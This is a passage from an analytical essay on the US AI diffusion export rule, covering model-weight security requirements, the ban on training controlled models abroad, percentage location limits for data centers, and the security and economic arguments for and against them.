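To run or fine-tune a model in Abu Dhabi, a company has to put the weights there. Paragraph 8 allowed this if the facility met the security requirements and a company from an approved country owned or operated it. An Emirati-owned data center that met those requirements would therefore have qualified if Microsoft ran it, but not if an Emirati company did.

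The security requirements for weights included keeping them on dedicated machines that held no other organization's data and limiting how fast information could leave through any connection that reached them. If someone could extract the whole weights file through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a well-defined interface, such as one that only answers users' queries. Extracting a one-terabyte file in six months requires about 64 kilobytes per second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

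### Weights as an export

BIS's rule also required a license to export controlled model weights to any country. The license exception for approved countries waived this requirement if the recipient had its headquarters in an approved country, was not located in an embargoed one, and kept the weights in a facility that met the security requirements. For recipients headquartered elsewhere, BIS would presume that license applications should be denied. A US lab could therefore send its weights to its own secure site in Poland without a license, but would probably be refused one to send them to a Polish company.

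BIS normally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. It made an exception for permanent employees of companies from approved countries, so an Indian engineer at a California lab could work on the weights without a license.

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign companies produced outside the United States. A new foreign direct product rule applied US export law to controlled weights produced on chips that were already subject to it. Fine-tuning a model on other chips afterward didn't remove it from US jurisdiction. Gibson Dunn called the scope "breathtaking" and said few closed models of this size would have fallen outside it, since US law already reached nearly all advanced chips. The firm doubted that foreign developers would even learn of the claim, let alone submit to US licensing. Those doubts seem well founded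 for a lab with no business in the United States, but a lab that depends on American cloud companies or expects to buy more Nvidia chips has much more reason to comply.

BIS publishes a list of red flags, signs that an exporter should look into a transaction before going ahead. Red flag 28 applied to any provider of computing that helped train a controlled model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the approved countries. If the customer sent the finished weights home over the internet, the provider might have aided an illegal export. BIS told providers to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, to apply for a license or tell the customer that it had to. In the preamble, BIS was particularly concerned about US subsidiaries of foreign companies that rented chips inside the United States.

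A red flag does not prohibit anything by itself. But National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) argues that 4E091 and the red flag together amounted to a presumption of illegal export, which in practice restricted cloud companies from renting to Chinese AI developers. When BIS dropped enforcement, the old gap in the rules on renting reopened.

### Chips that came without the ban

The training ban was a condition of universal and national status, so it did not cover every large data center. Whether it applied depended on how the owner had obtained its chips.

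| How the owner got the chips | Training its own controlled model | Renting chips out to train one |
|---|---|---|
| Universal or national status | Only in approved countries | Only in approved countries, for companies headquartered in them |
| Exception for approved countries | Allowed | Only for companies headquartered and located in approved countries |
| Ordinary license | No general ban, but BIS could add conditions | No general ban, but BIS could add conditions |
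| Exception for small orders | No ban, but too few chips | No ban, but too few chips |

In the third row's case, an Indian company with ordinary licenses could have trained a controlled model in India without exporting anything, as long as the weights stayed with the company there. BIS relied on the country allocation to prevent this, describing the allocation as enough for any model "short of the frontier." But it was large enough to train a model of 10^26 operations in seven to ten weeks. A company that got most of India's allocation could therefore have trained such a model at home, which a company with national status and several times as many chips could not have done.

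### A run split between Texas and Abu Dhabi

Suppose a US company with universal status trains a model on 1.25 × 10^26 operations and wants to do a fifth of the work in Abu Dhabi. If the two sites work on the model together, the words "in whole or in part" prohibit this. The paragraph makes no exception for a small foreign share.

The order of the work could affect how the limit applies. If the company finishes a model of 10^26 operations in Texas and then fine-tunes it in Abu Dhabi with another 0.25 × 10^26, it exactly reaches the 25 percent allowance. If it does the same 0.25 × 10^26 in Abu Dhabi first, it could argue that the model was far below the threshold while it was there. That argument is weak because, as BIS observed, developers set a budget of operations before they begin, so the company would have known it was doing part of a controlled run.

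The limit could be stricter for a smaller model. If the company does 0.8 × 10^26 operations in Texas and 0.2 × 10^26 in Abu Dhabi, the second stage brings the total to the threshold. The allowance covers fine-tuning a model that is already controlled, and this model was not yet controlled when it left Texas. Read literally, paragraph 7 therefore bars the company from doing the second stage in Abu Dhabi, even though it could add 0.25 × 10^26 operations abroad to a larger model.

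### Reinforcement learning larger than pretraining

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts many tasks, and its weights change according to how well it did. Reinforcement learning once used much less computing power than pretraining, but it can now use as much or more.

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 10^26 operations and wants to do another 1.5 × 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning, all in Abu Dhabi. Even if the reinforcement learning counts as fine-tuning, it is 150 percent of the original training, six times the 25 percent allowance.

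How much it could have moved depends on what the "original" model is. If that means the pretrained model, the limit is 0.25 × 10^26, or a tenth of the total. The company could instead do most of the reinforcement learning in Texas and call the result the original. If T is the total number of operations and A the number done abroad, the allowance then requires

A ≤ 0.25 × (T − A), and therefore A ≤ T / 5.

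With a total of 2.5 × 10^26 operations, the company could do 0.5 × 10^26 in Abu Dhabi. The word "original" suggests that it could not repeat the process by treating each fine-tuned version as the original for the next round.

The limit is also hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because much of the computation consists of the model attempting tasks, which is technically inference. A company could generate the attempts in Abu Dhabi, send them to Texas and update the weights there. It would argue that the Abu Dhabi site was only running a model or collecting training data, neither of which BIS restricted. BIS could reply that the attempts are an integral part of the training run, and the phrase "in part" is broad enough to support that reading. I would not expect a careful company to have relied on the first argument to build a campus without asking BIS.

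### A French lab in the US and an Indian lab in Japan

France is an approved country, so a US cloud company with universal status can rent chips in Virginia to a French lab, and red flag 28 doesn't apply. The lab can bring the trained model's weights home to Paris without a license if its facility there meets the security requirements. The weights remain subject to US law, so the lab would need a license to give them to a customer in Warsaw, though it could sell that customer access to the model.

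If the lab's ultimate parent is Emirati, paragraph 7 still seems to permit the rental, because it refers only to where the customer is headquartered. But red flag 28 and the license exception for weights also depend on the ultimate parent, so the cloud company would have to make inquiries and the lab would probably need a license to move its own model to its home country.

An Indian lab that wants to rent chips in Japan to train a model above the threshold faces several obstacles, even though Japan is an approved country. If the Japanese cloud company has universal status, paragraph 7 prohibits the rental. If it bought its chips under the exception for approved countries, it certified that it would not rent them out for such training without BIS's permission. A provider that bought its chips before 2025 might be bound by neither restriction, but it would still face red flag 28, and the weights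 would be subject to US law because of the chips. Sending them to India would require a license, with a presumption of denial. The lab could rent the same chips to train a model below the threshold, or to run models, without any of these problems.

### Which limit mattered more for a Gulf campus

For a campus meant to train the largest models, the ban in paragraph 7 mattered more than the 7 percent limit. A company could meet the 7 percent limit by building enough elsewhere, or avoid it by choosing national status. But the ban applied under both kinds of status, whatever the size of the company's fleet, starting with the first controlled training run at the site. Ordinary licenses did not automatically include the ban, but they were a poor way to supply a site this large.

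The moving threshold would not have changed this limit much. If open models had raised the threshold, a company could have trained models in the Gulf that were about as good as what anyone could download, while its best closed models stayed in the approved countries.

The campus would still have had plenty of work. Fine-tuning a model that took 10^27 operations to train could use up to 2.5 × 10^26, which would occupy 100,000 H100s for two to three months, and the site could have served customers the rest of the time. The main constraint on such a campus was the 7 percent limit, which capped its size. That limit would still have applied if BIS had authorized training there, because paragraph 7 allowed BIS to lift the training ban for a particular company but did not relax the location limits.

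## The security argument for keeping frontier training at home

The location limits and the training ban both started from the view that it matters which country a large AI cluster is in, even when an American company owns it. Nobody in the Biden administration published the whole case for this in one place. BIS gave part of it in the preamble to the diffusion rule, the White House gave another part in its fact sheet, and supporters outside government added to it during 2025. Put together, the argument has four premises:

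1. Whoever hosts the largest clusters gains some control over the most advanced AI.
2. A host government can seize the chips, force the company to give it access, or help someone steal a model's weights.
3. US law and US inspectors reach a site in Texas better than a site in Abu Dhabi.
4. Without limits, cheap power and state money would draw the training of the largest models abroad.

The official documents support some of these premises better than others. When BIS explained how the spread of AI affects national security, it wrote about theft and about diversion to hostile countries. It didn't mention a host government taking over a data center, or compare what US inspectors can do at home and abroad. Those two points are the most natural explanation for limits that covered an American company's own buildings, but they are inferred from the rule and not stated in BIS's explanation.

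### What a host country gains

Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of controlled chips, and leading developers planned to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade. BIS therefore wanted these clusters "built in destinations that pose comparatively low risks of diversion or misuse." Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, argued in its April 2025 submission on the rule that America's AI dominance was "contingent on America's continued compute advantage." Its public summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), linked this advantage to national security and prosperity.

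Neither argument shows that the advantage depends on which country the chips are in. A host government controls the power supply, the permits and the police, so it can bargain for a share of the capacity or threaten to shut the site down. But it doesn't get the training code, the data or the engineers, and it can't order a company in California to train a model for it.

People who favored more exports made a related point about ownership. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) distinguished control, diffusion and leverage as rival US strategies. On the leverage view, an American-owned campus in Abu Dhabi is an asset to the United States because the UAE comes to rely on a company that answers to the US government. BIS accepted part of this argument. It offered universal status only to companies from approved countries, and it allowed controlled weights to be stored in a secure Abu Dhabi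 data center if such a company ran it.

The reply is that the host country gains leverage too. A company with 5 percent of its computing power in the UAE can walk away from a dispute with the government there, but a company with 40 percent there has a strong reason to lobby Washington on the UAE's behalf. On this reasoning, a cap on the share makes sense even for someone who wants American companies to build abroad.

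Oracle's *America Last* (2025) disputed a premise of the diffusion rule, that the US lead in chips and AI was large enough for limits on global supply to hold China back. It cited DeepSeek as evidence against this premise. Oracle had a commercial interest because it was expanding its cloud business in countries that the limits covered, such as Malaysia. Anthropic rented its computing power and would have borne little of the cost of the limits directly.

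The evidence since then is mixed. In Senate testimony in December 2025, Chhabra (2025), who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, said Chinese labs were using distillation partly to compensate for their shortage of computing power. Distillation means training a smaller model to mimic a larger one. His account supports the view that computing power matters, because otherwise the labs would not need a substitute. But it also means that a competitor can narrow the gap without hosting any American chips, because distillation uses a model's answers, which are the same whether the model runs in Virginia or Abu Dhabi.

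So computing power probably matters more for reaching the frontier first than for catching up. BIS seems to have had this kind of lead in mind. One benefit it listed was time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safety measures before the largest clusters and the best weights spread around the world.

### Seizure

The diffusion rule would have let a company with a million H100s keep at most 70,000 of them in the UAE. At realistic speeds, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for a training run, in five to seven weeks. If the UAE government took over the site and had capable engineers, it could train a model at that threshold or rent the chips to someone who would.

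The usual objection is that the host would gain little and would lose access to the next generation of chips, spare parts and software updates. Foreign companies would also stop building there. For a government like the UAE's, which wants its country to become a center of the AI industry, those losses would far outweigh the gains.

This is a good objection in normal times, but the threat of a cutoff deters much less once relations have broken down. The closest precedent is in aviation. After Western governments sanctioned Russia in 2022, Russian airlines kept more than 400 aircraft leased from foreign owners and went on flying many of them, although Boeing and Airbus had stopped supplying parts.

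Most of the chips would probably keep working too. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches, so a seized cluster would go on working with the software it had. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If each interruption had destroyed a chip, which overstates the losses, the cluster would have lost about 9 percent of its chips a year. At that rate, the new owner of a seized cluster would still have more than four fifths of its chips after two years, though they would be well behind the newest generation.

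There is no well-known case of a government seizing an American company's AI cluster. The risk is real but small in most years, and it is highest in countries whose relations with Washington could collapse quickly.

The location limits protected the American side fairly well, since a company that lost its UAE site would still have had at least 93 percent of its computing power. They did much less to limit what the host could gain, because they applied to each company separately, and a government could have seized several companies' sites at once.

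### Theft and forced access

BIS wrote that sending the best models abroad, or the chips for training them, "increases the risk of theft or diversion" whatever the destination. It considered the risk greatest for the most advanced models, and believed a single theft could do permanent harm because a thief can copy the weights and send them anywhere.

A host government has advantages that an ordinary hacker lacks. It can get its people hired at the site, threaten local staff, or send police to demand the encryption keys. The diffusion rule's limits on outgoing connections would slow a thief copying a model over the network, but someone could carry a one-terabyte model out on a portable drive.

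Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Some newer processors reduce the exposure by keeping data encrypted whenever it leaves the processor. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company defeated protections of this kind using physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, in an attack they called TEE.fail. Whoever controls the building therefore has a real advantage in getting at the weights.

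For preventing theft, the rules on storing weights and the ban on frontier training mattered far more than the 7 percent limit on chips. The weights of a one-terabyte model fit in the memory of two servers with eight H100s each, so a company could have kept 1 percent of its chips in the UAE and still had its best model there, serving customers, with every weight exposed to whoever controlled the building. The training ban at least kept unreleased models, partly trained versions and the engineers' own tools out of the country.

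Strict security standards might have served the same purpose as limits on location. Universal status already required such standards, and Anthropic proposed requirements for governments as well. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) reported in March that the company wanted Washington to require a government-to-government agreement before a country could host certain data centers with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. Under the proposal, countries with a high risk of smuggling would have had to align their export controls with US controls and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

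Standards are the better tool against burglars, careless staff and remote hackers. They are much less effective against the host government, since guards and locked server rooms don't stop a state with a court order or an army. An agreement between governments addresses that problem, but only while the host honors it. The two approaches are compatible, and Anthropic supported both the diffusion rule and the agreements.

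There is little public evidence on how secure foreign sites are in practice. The yearly assessments under the diffusion rule would have produced some, but BIS dropped enforcement eight months before companies had to meet the security requirements.

The best-known leaks of model weights came through people who had permission to use them and did not involve a host government. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with researchers. In early 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer. These cases are weak evidence about state theft, though, because a government that stole a frontier model would be unlikely to post it online.

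### The same risks in approved countries

BIS conceded that theft is a risk even when the owner is a vetted company and the host is "a U.S. ally with a robust export control system." Yet the rule would have let a US company put half its AI computing power in any one of the 18 partner countries.

Some of those governments have used the kind of power that worries supporters of this argument. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that the British government had ordered Apple to give it access to users' encrypted cloud data. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and suspended the order some weeks later. Neither case involved AI models or American chips, but a government with such powers could use them on a data center.

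Taiwan is the hardest case for the location limits. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. Yet a US company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 500,000 of them in Taiwan and only 70,000 in Switzerland. If the worry is that China might get the chips, Taiwan should have had the lower limit.

Taiwan qualifies because BIS's two tests for approved countries concerned diversion and how local companies would use AI, not invasion or seizure. A defender of the list could add that most approved countries are military allies that share intelligence with Washington and would not want to pass a stolen model to China. But the same is true of Poland, a NATO member that BIS put in the middle group.

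The tests did not cover physical attack either. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had directly struck two of its data centers in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. These were general cloud sites, not frontier training clusters, and the attacks involved neither theft nor seizure by the host country. The limits would have reduced the share of an American company's chips within range of such attacks, though BIS did not give this as a reason for them. They would not have helped a company that had put the same chips in Taiwan or South Korea, which also have hostile neighbors.

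### How far US law reaches

Federal agents with a warrant can enter a data center in Texas, question the staff and arrest someone the same day, but at a site in Abu Dhabi they need the local government's cooperation. BIS also has few people to send abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in 2023 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS said it required licenses for chips worldwide partly to know where they were and who was using them for what.

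US authorities keep much of this reach over a large American company, though, even when its data centers are abroad. They can question Microsoft's executives in Washington State, demand its records and withdraw its export permissions. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, they can also require American cloud companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad.

Washington can't protect an overseas site through the company that runs it. If a host government sends soldiers into the building, Microsoft's willingness to obey BIS makes no difference. The jurisdiction argument is therefore strongest where it overlaps with the argument about seizure, and fairly weak as an argument about supervising the company.

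Domestic sites aren't safe either:

- In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department later issued the diffusion rule. A federal review board found that the intrusion was preventable.
- In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers.
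- In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to send at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s to China.

The email hackers never had to enter a building, so the location of Microsoft's servers gave no protection. The Houston smugglers bought chips as resellers, so a limit on where cloud companies install their own chips wouldn't have affected them. Ding's case better supports the limits, because the FBI could search his home and a US court could try him. Even so, he was arrested after he had copied the files, and convicting him couldn't undo the theft. US jurisdiction helps deter and punish insiders, but it does less to prevent a theft planned by a foreign state.

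### Would the training have gone abroad?

The White House considered it essential "that we do not offshore this critical technology." Anthropic likewise approved of the diffusion rule for helping to ensure that the coming buildout "happens in America by American firms," according to McKay in *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls*.

The record before 2025 only modestly supports this premise. American companies could then build in most of the world without a license, yet the largest known training clusters, such as xAI's in Memphis, were in the United States. Foreign state money didn't necessarily pull construction abroad either. MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment firm, was among the first investors in Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank that began building in Texas.

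But the countries with the best combination of cheap power and state money were in the Gulf, and advanced chip exports there had needed a license since October 2023, so nobody had seen what American companies would do if they could build in Abu Dhabi as freely as in Ohio. BIS thought US developers "may need" to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead, which suggests it took the incentive to build there seriously.

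There is some tension between denying that companies would have moved much of their computing power abroad and calling the limits ruinous. The 50 percent limit would have barely constrained companies that planned to keep most of their computing power at home anyway, so it could have seriously hurt only those planning to go abroad on a large scale. Both claims can be true only if they refer to different companies or different limits. The 7 percent limit, for example, could have stopped a single large campus in the Gulf even for a company that kept 80 percent of its chips in the United States.

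### Shares instead of a ban

Banning large sites outside the approved countries would have been a simpler response to security concerns than setting percentage limits, but BIS wanted American companies to operate abroad. They might need clusters there, and might have to store models there to serve foreign customers well. BIS also thought the world would not get the full benefit of AI unless vetted companies outside the United States could obtain large quantities of chips or advanced models.

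The White House also had a strategic reason to allow some training abroad, since it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails." The Carnegie Endowment commentary *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), published the day the rule was released, described an attempt to set the export and security terms for the whole AI market. Heim (2025) asked in the RAND paper *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* whether export controls could create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States. A ban would have given up that aim in most of the world, since a country that can't host American data centers has little reason to accept American terms.

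The drafters came close to banning the activity that worried them most, the training of controlled models. The percentage limits governed everything else, mainly running models for customers. These limits let a company serve customers worldwide from abroad while keeping most of its computing power, and so its ability to train the next model, at home or with partners.

A percentage also needs less upkeep than a fixed number. BIS would have had to set new national-status ceilings after 2027, but the universal-status shares would not have needed revising as fleets grew. Universal status was meant to last, and the White House called it "global and enduring."

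The drawback of a percentage cap is that it allows more chips as a company grows. For a company with 5 million H100-equivalents, 7 percent is 350,000, more than BIS would allow any holder of national status in 2027. Any risk that depends on the number of chips in a country therefore grows with the company.

### Why a separate limit for each country

BIS did not explain in the preamble why it added the 7 percent limit to the 25 percent one. Without the 7 percent limit, a company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 250,000 in the UAE. BIS's figures suggest that this would have been close to the size of a frontier cluster at the end of 2025. It described the national-status ceilings as about twelve months behind the frontier, and the ceiling for the end of 2026 was 270,000 H100-equivalents. The same method gives a frontier cluster of 100,000 at the end of 2024, which is about what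 xAI had in Memphis at the time.

So the 25 percent limit alone would have let a company of this size build a nearly frontier-size cluster in one middle country. The 7 percent limit cut that to 70,000, about a quarter of the frontier size.

Spreading the chips would also have limited what any one government could take or threaten. A company that used its full 25 percent would have had to divide it among at least four middle-tier countries, so a crisis in one would have left most of its foreign capacity running. The spread would also have put American data centers in more countries, serving the aim of building an American-led ecosystem.

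### Whether 7 percent follows from a calculation

BIS wrote that the national-status ceilings came from "an extensive analysis" of how large training clusters were and how fast they would grow. It gave no such basis for the 50, 25 and 7 percent location limits in the paragraph of the preamble that sets them out. The White House fact sheet adds only an estimate for the 7 percent limit, "likely amounting to hundreds of thousands of chips."

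If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000 chips in one country, that estimate implies a company with at least 2.9 million chips worldwide. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft, Nvidia's largest customer in 2024, bought about 485,000 chips of the H100's generation that year, and 7 percent of those is about 34,000. Microsoft had other chips, and its fleet was growing quickly, but the White House was probably describing what the largest companies might have a few years later, or the total over several countries.

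Three purposes could in principle have produced the number, and none of them leads to exactly 7:

| Possible purpose | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Keep a company's chips in one country below frontier size at the end of 2025 (about 270,000) | 7 percent works only for fleets under 3.9 million |
| Match the national-status ceiling at the end of 2025 (100,000) | 7 percent matches only for a fleet of 1.43 million |
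| Spread the 25 percent over at least four countries | Any limit from 6.25 to just under 8.33 percent does this |

The first two would have called for a fixed number of chips, since the same percentage allows each company a different number. The third fits a percentage, but 6.5 or 8 would have served as well as 7. A plausible guess is that officials wanted to let American companies build substantially in each country while staying well short of a frontier cluster, and settled on 7 as a judgment or a compromise between agencies. Many regulatory limits are set this way, and a rough number can still be reasonable. But without a stated calculation, a company that wanted 10 percent in the UAE had no way to show BIS that the extra 3 percentage points would do no harm.

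## What the limits would have cost: power, allies and Chinese chips

Oracle began criticizing the diffusion rule several weeks before BIS published it, and Nvidia, Microsoft and the European Commission soon joined in. The opponents argued that American companies would have to build where electricity was scarce, that friendly countries would resent Washington treating them as risks, and that buyers who couldn't get enough American chips would turn to Chinese ones.

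The companies that lobbied against the rule had money at stake. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against it, that Nvidia earned more from chip sales abroad than in the United States, and that 17 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from China. Microsoft and Oracle both ran data centers in middle countries.

### How much computing power American companies had abroad

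The big American cloud companies don't publish the share of their AI chips that sits abroad, but two figures from Epoch AI limit how large it can be. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that since 2022 about 72 percent of all AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for the rest of the world.

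If the five companies owned every AI chip outside the United States and China, and none in China, their foreign share would be 18/71, or about 25 percent. The true figure must be lower, because Japanese, European and Gulf companies own many of those chips. As a group, the five therefore kept at least three quarters of their computing power at home, far from the 50 percent limit.

The margin was probably smaller when BIS wrote the rule. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that repeats Epoch AI's yearly figures, puts the US share of new computing power at 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024. If the United States had 60 percent and China 10, other countries had 30. The five companies owned 63 percent of the world total in early 2024. Under the same extreme assumption, that they owned all the computing power in those other countries, their foreign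 share would have been 30/63, or 48 percent, which is still under the limit.

A separate count of large clusters gives a lower foreign share. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in such clusters as of May 2025 and China had 15 percent, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries. But Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) caution in *GPU Clusters* that this count covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's clusters.

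An average across companies can hide one that exceeds the limits. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) used the research firm SemiAnalysis's tracking of individual data centers to assess each company separately. They expected all the major American cloud companies to keep well over half of their computing power in the United States for the next few years, and to stay under the 25 percent limit for middle countries. But Microsoft would be "right up against the line" because of its planned investments in Malaysia, and Oracle was "way over the limitations."

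As a rough check based on the companies' own announcements, the table compares each company's planned capital spending for 2025 with a large commitment it had announced in one middle country. Microsoft's and Oracle's budgets are for fiscal years that ended in mid-2025.

| Company | Planned spending | 7 percent of it | Commitment in one middle country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion | $5.6 billion | India, $3 billion over two years |
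| Amazon | About $100 billion | $7 billion | India, $12.7 billion by 2030 |
| Google | $75 billion | $5.3 billion | Malaysia, $2 billion |
| Meta | $60 to 65 billion | About $4.4 billion | Singapore, about $1 billion |
| Oracle | About $16 billion | $1.1 billion | Malaysia, more than $6.5 billion |

Spending is a poor proxy for computing power because these budgets also cover buildings and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Even so, the first four companies look comfortably within the limit, and Oracle doesn't. Spread over five years, Oracle's Malaysian commitment would come to $1.3 billion a year, or about 8 percent of its budget.

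The limit's effect on Microsoft is harder to judge. Microsoft had announced $2.2 billion for Malaysia over four years, or less than 1 percent of its budget each year. Patel and his colleagues must have counted much more than that to put Microsoft near 7 percent, probably including data centers that other companies were building for it to lease in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Microsoft could have left those buildings to someone else, so the 7 percent limit looks more like a restriction on its future growth in one country than a reason to dismantle anything.

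In July 2025 Oracle agreed with OpenAI to develop another 4.5 gigawatts of data centers in the United States. If Oracle owned all the chips in them, that contract alone would have raised its limit in each middle country by about 315 megawatts. Oracle had the most to fear from the limits in January, but it would probably have outgrown much of the problem within a few years.

### Electricity

Ken Glueck, the Oracle executive vice president who led the company's campaign against the rule, wrote that power and bandwidth determine where companies build. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), he argued that the rule ignored twenty years of investment made on that basis.

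Patel and his colleagues supported part of this argument, although they expected the limits to bind few companies. Demand for AI computing was straining the US supply of electrical equipment and power plants, and foreign developers were offering large sites as an alternative. Patel's group gave as its most striking example a 4.75-gigawatt campus that Scala Data Centers planned in Brazil, next to an existing 3-gigawatt substation and near unused wind and hydroelectric power. A single American company with universal status could have filled the campus only if its worldwide fleet totaled about 68 gigawatts. Ten companies sharing the campus would each have needed about 6.8 gigawatts worldwide, still a large amount.

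So the 7 percent limit would have ruled out some very attractive sites, but American companies mostly don't seem to have needed them. BIS never enforced the limits, and American companies could have built in Brazil, India, Malaysia or Poland without a license. Yet the US share of the world's new AI computing power rose to about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's account of the Epoch AI data. The Gulf states are an exception. Chips sent there still needed licenses, so their low share partly reflects what Washington allowed.

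American sites also grew much faster than the opponents' argument implied. The largest AI data center in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 946 megawatts of capacity in September 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, it would pass 3.5 gigawatts in the first half of 2028.

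It may not continue. In August 2026, a pause on grid approvals for data centers hit Texas, which many developers had chosen because it could connect them quickly. Suppose such pauses had spread, and a company with 7.5 gigawatts at home and 2.5 abroad couldn't connect any new site in the United States. Under the 50 percent limit, it could have added 5 gigawatts abroad, growing by 50 percent, before half its fleet was outside the country. A company doubling its fleet every year would have used up that room in about seven months, so the limit would have become severe only if the delay at home lasted longer than that.

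Much of the growth abroad would have had to be in partner countries, because only a quarter of the fleet could be in middle countries. Defenders of the limits could point out that several partners had power to spare. France exported a record 89 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported in 2024, an average of about 10 gigawatts, and Norway, Sweden and Canada have large hydroelectric systems. Power was harder to get in some others, such as Ireland, where the grid operator had in effect stopped connecting new data centers around Dublin.

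Microsoft gave a different reason for building abroad in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, its February 2025 appeal to the new administration. It wrote that it had to build in other countries so that customers there could use its AI services without delay. Delay matters for some services, such as voice assistants, but a signal takes only about a tenth of a second to travel from Warsaw to Virginia and back, while a model may take many seconds to generate an answer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many clusters are available remotely, so a cluster's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it. Laws that require banks or hospitals to keep data in their own country are probably a stronger reason to build locally, but sites built for that reason rarely need to be near frontier size.

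Glueck's proposal was narrower than the location limits. He agreed that Washington must control frontier model development outside the United States. He argued that very large data centers use too much power to hide, so the government could find out who controlled them and who their customers were, and regulate those. That would have spared ordinary cloud regions but targeted the same giant campuses that the 7 percent limit was most likely to stop.

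### Who would have gained

The limits were part of a package that favored the largest American cloud companies. Patel and his colleagues called the rule "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google," because those companies could expect universal status while their smaller foreign rivals shared the country allocations.

Renting out AI chips is an easier business to enter than general cloud computing, and by 2025 many countries had local companies trying it, often with government support. A Malaysian company without national status would have had to compete for licenses under Malaysia's allocation. Patel and his colleagues calculated that one cluster of about 13,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, costing roughly $1 billion, would use up a country's whole allocation. Microsoft and Amazon could have kept adding chips in Malaysia, up to 7 percent of their own fleets, without using any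 of Malaysia's allocation.

The security rules would have helped the largest companies too. Glueck complained that almost no commercial data center met the FedRAMP High standard and that meeting it everywhere would change the economics of the business. But Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had experience with the standard from selling cloud services to the US government, while a new company in Jakarta would have had none. Companies that rent out data center space, such as those in Johor, also stood to lose tenants.

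Glueck wrote that officials had defended the rule as protecting American cloud companies from global competition, and replied that "we don't need a ride." Microsoft wanted to keep the security standards and drop the numerical caps. This would have suited Microsoft, since the standards were hardest for small competitors to meet and the caps limited its own growth. But dropping the caps would also have freed its local competitors to grow, so self-interest explains only part of its position.

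The five companies increased their share of the market without the rule, from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rule might have sped this up in middle countries, but even there a local company with national status would have had a higher ceiling in 2027 than an American company with fewer than 4.6 million H100s.

### Allies in the middle group

On the day BIS released the rule, the European Commission's heads of technology and trade objected that it restricted some EU countries and their companies. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk." The two officials said they had raised their concerns with the Biden administration and looked forward to working with the next one. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for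 the European technology industry, said the rule treated NATO allies unequally and could strain the transatlantic partnership.

Ten EU members were approved countries and 17 were not. BIS treated a data center in Dresden, Germany, very differently from one in Wrocław, Poland, although the cities are a few hours apart by road and goods cross the border without customs checks. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), a research institute in Warsaw, was struck by the effect on EU unity. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), it expected no noticeable harm to Poland in the short term, but thought that in the long term the restrictions could hurt the country's ability to develop advanced models and carry out its digital strategy for 2035.

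Polish projects in early 2025 were far smaller than the country's allocation, but a company planning a data center there needs to know what it can buy in five years as well as this year. Microsoft said its customers in second-tier countries worried about future supply, and that Polish leaders were asking why their country had been put in that tier. Microsoft's president had just been in Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion, which would use electrical generators built in Indiana.

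The rule's reasoning was weakest for countries like Poland and Portugal. BIS's criteria for approving countries were based on whether a government could stop chips from leaking to adversaries. EU members all apply the same EU regulation on goods with military uses, although they enforce their export controls separately and enforcement can differ significantly. It is hard to see why Spain qualified and Portugal did not. Glueck observed that neither of the two US threat assessments cited in the draft rule named Portugal as a concern.

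Other classifications were odd in their own way:

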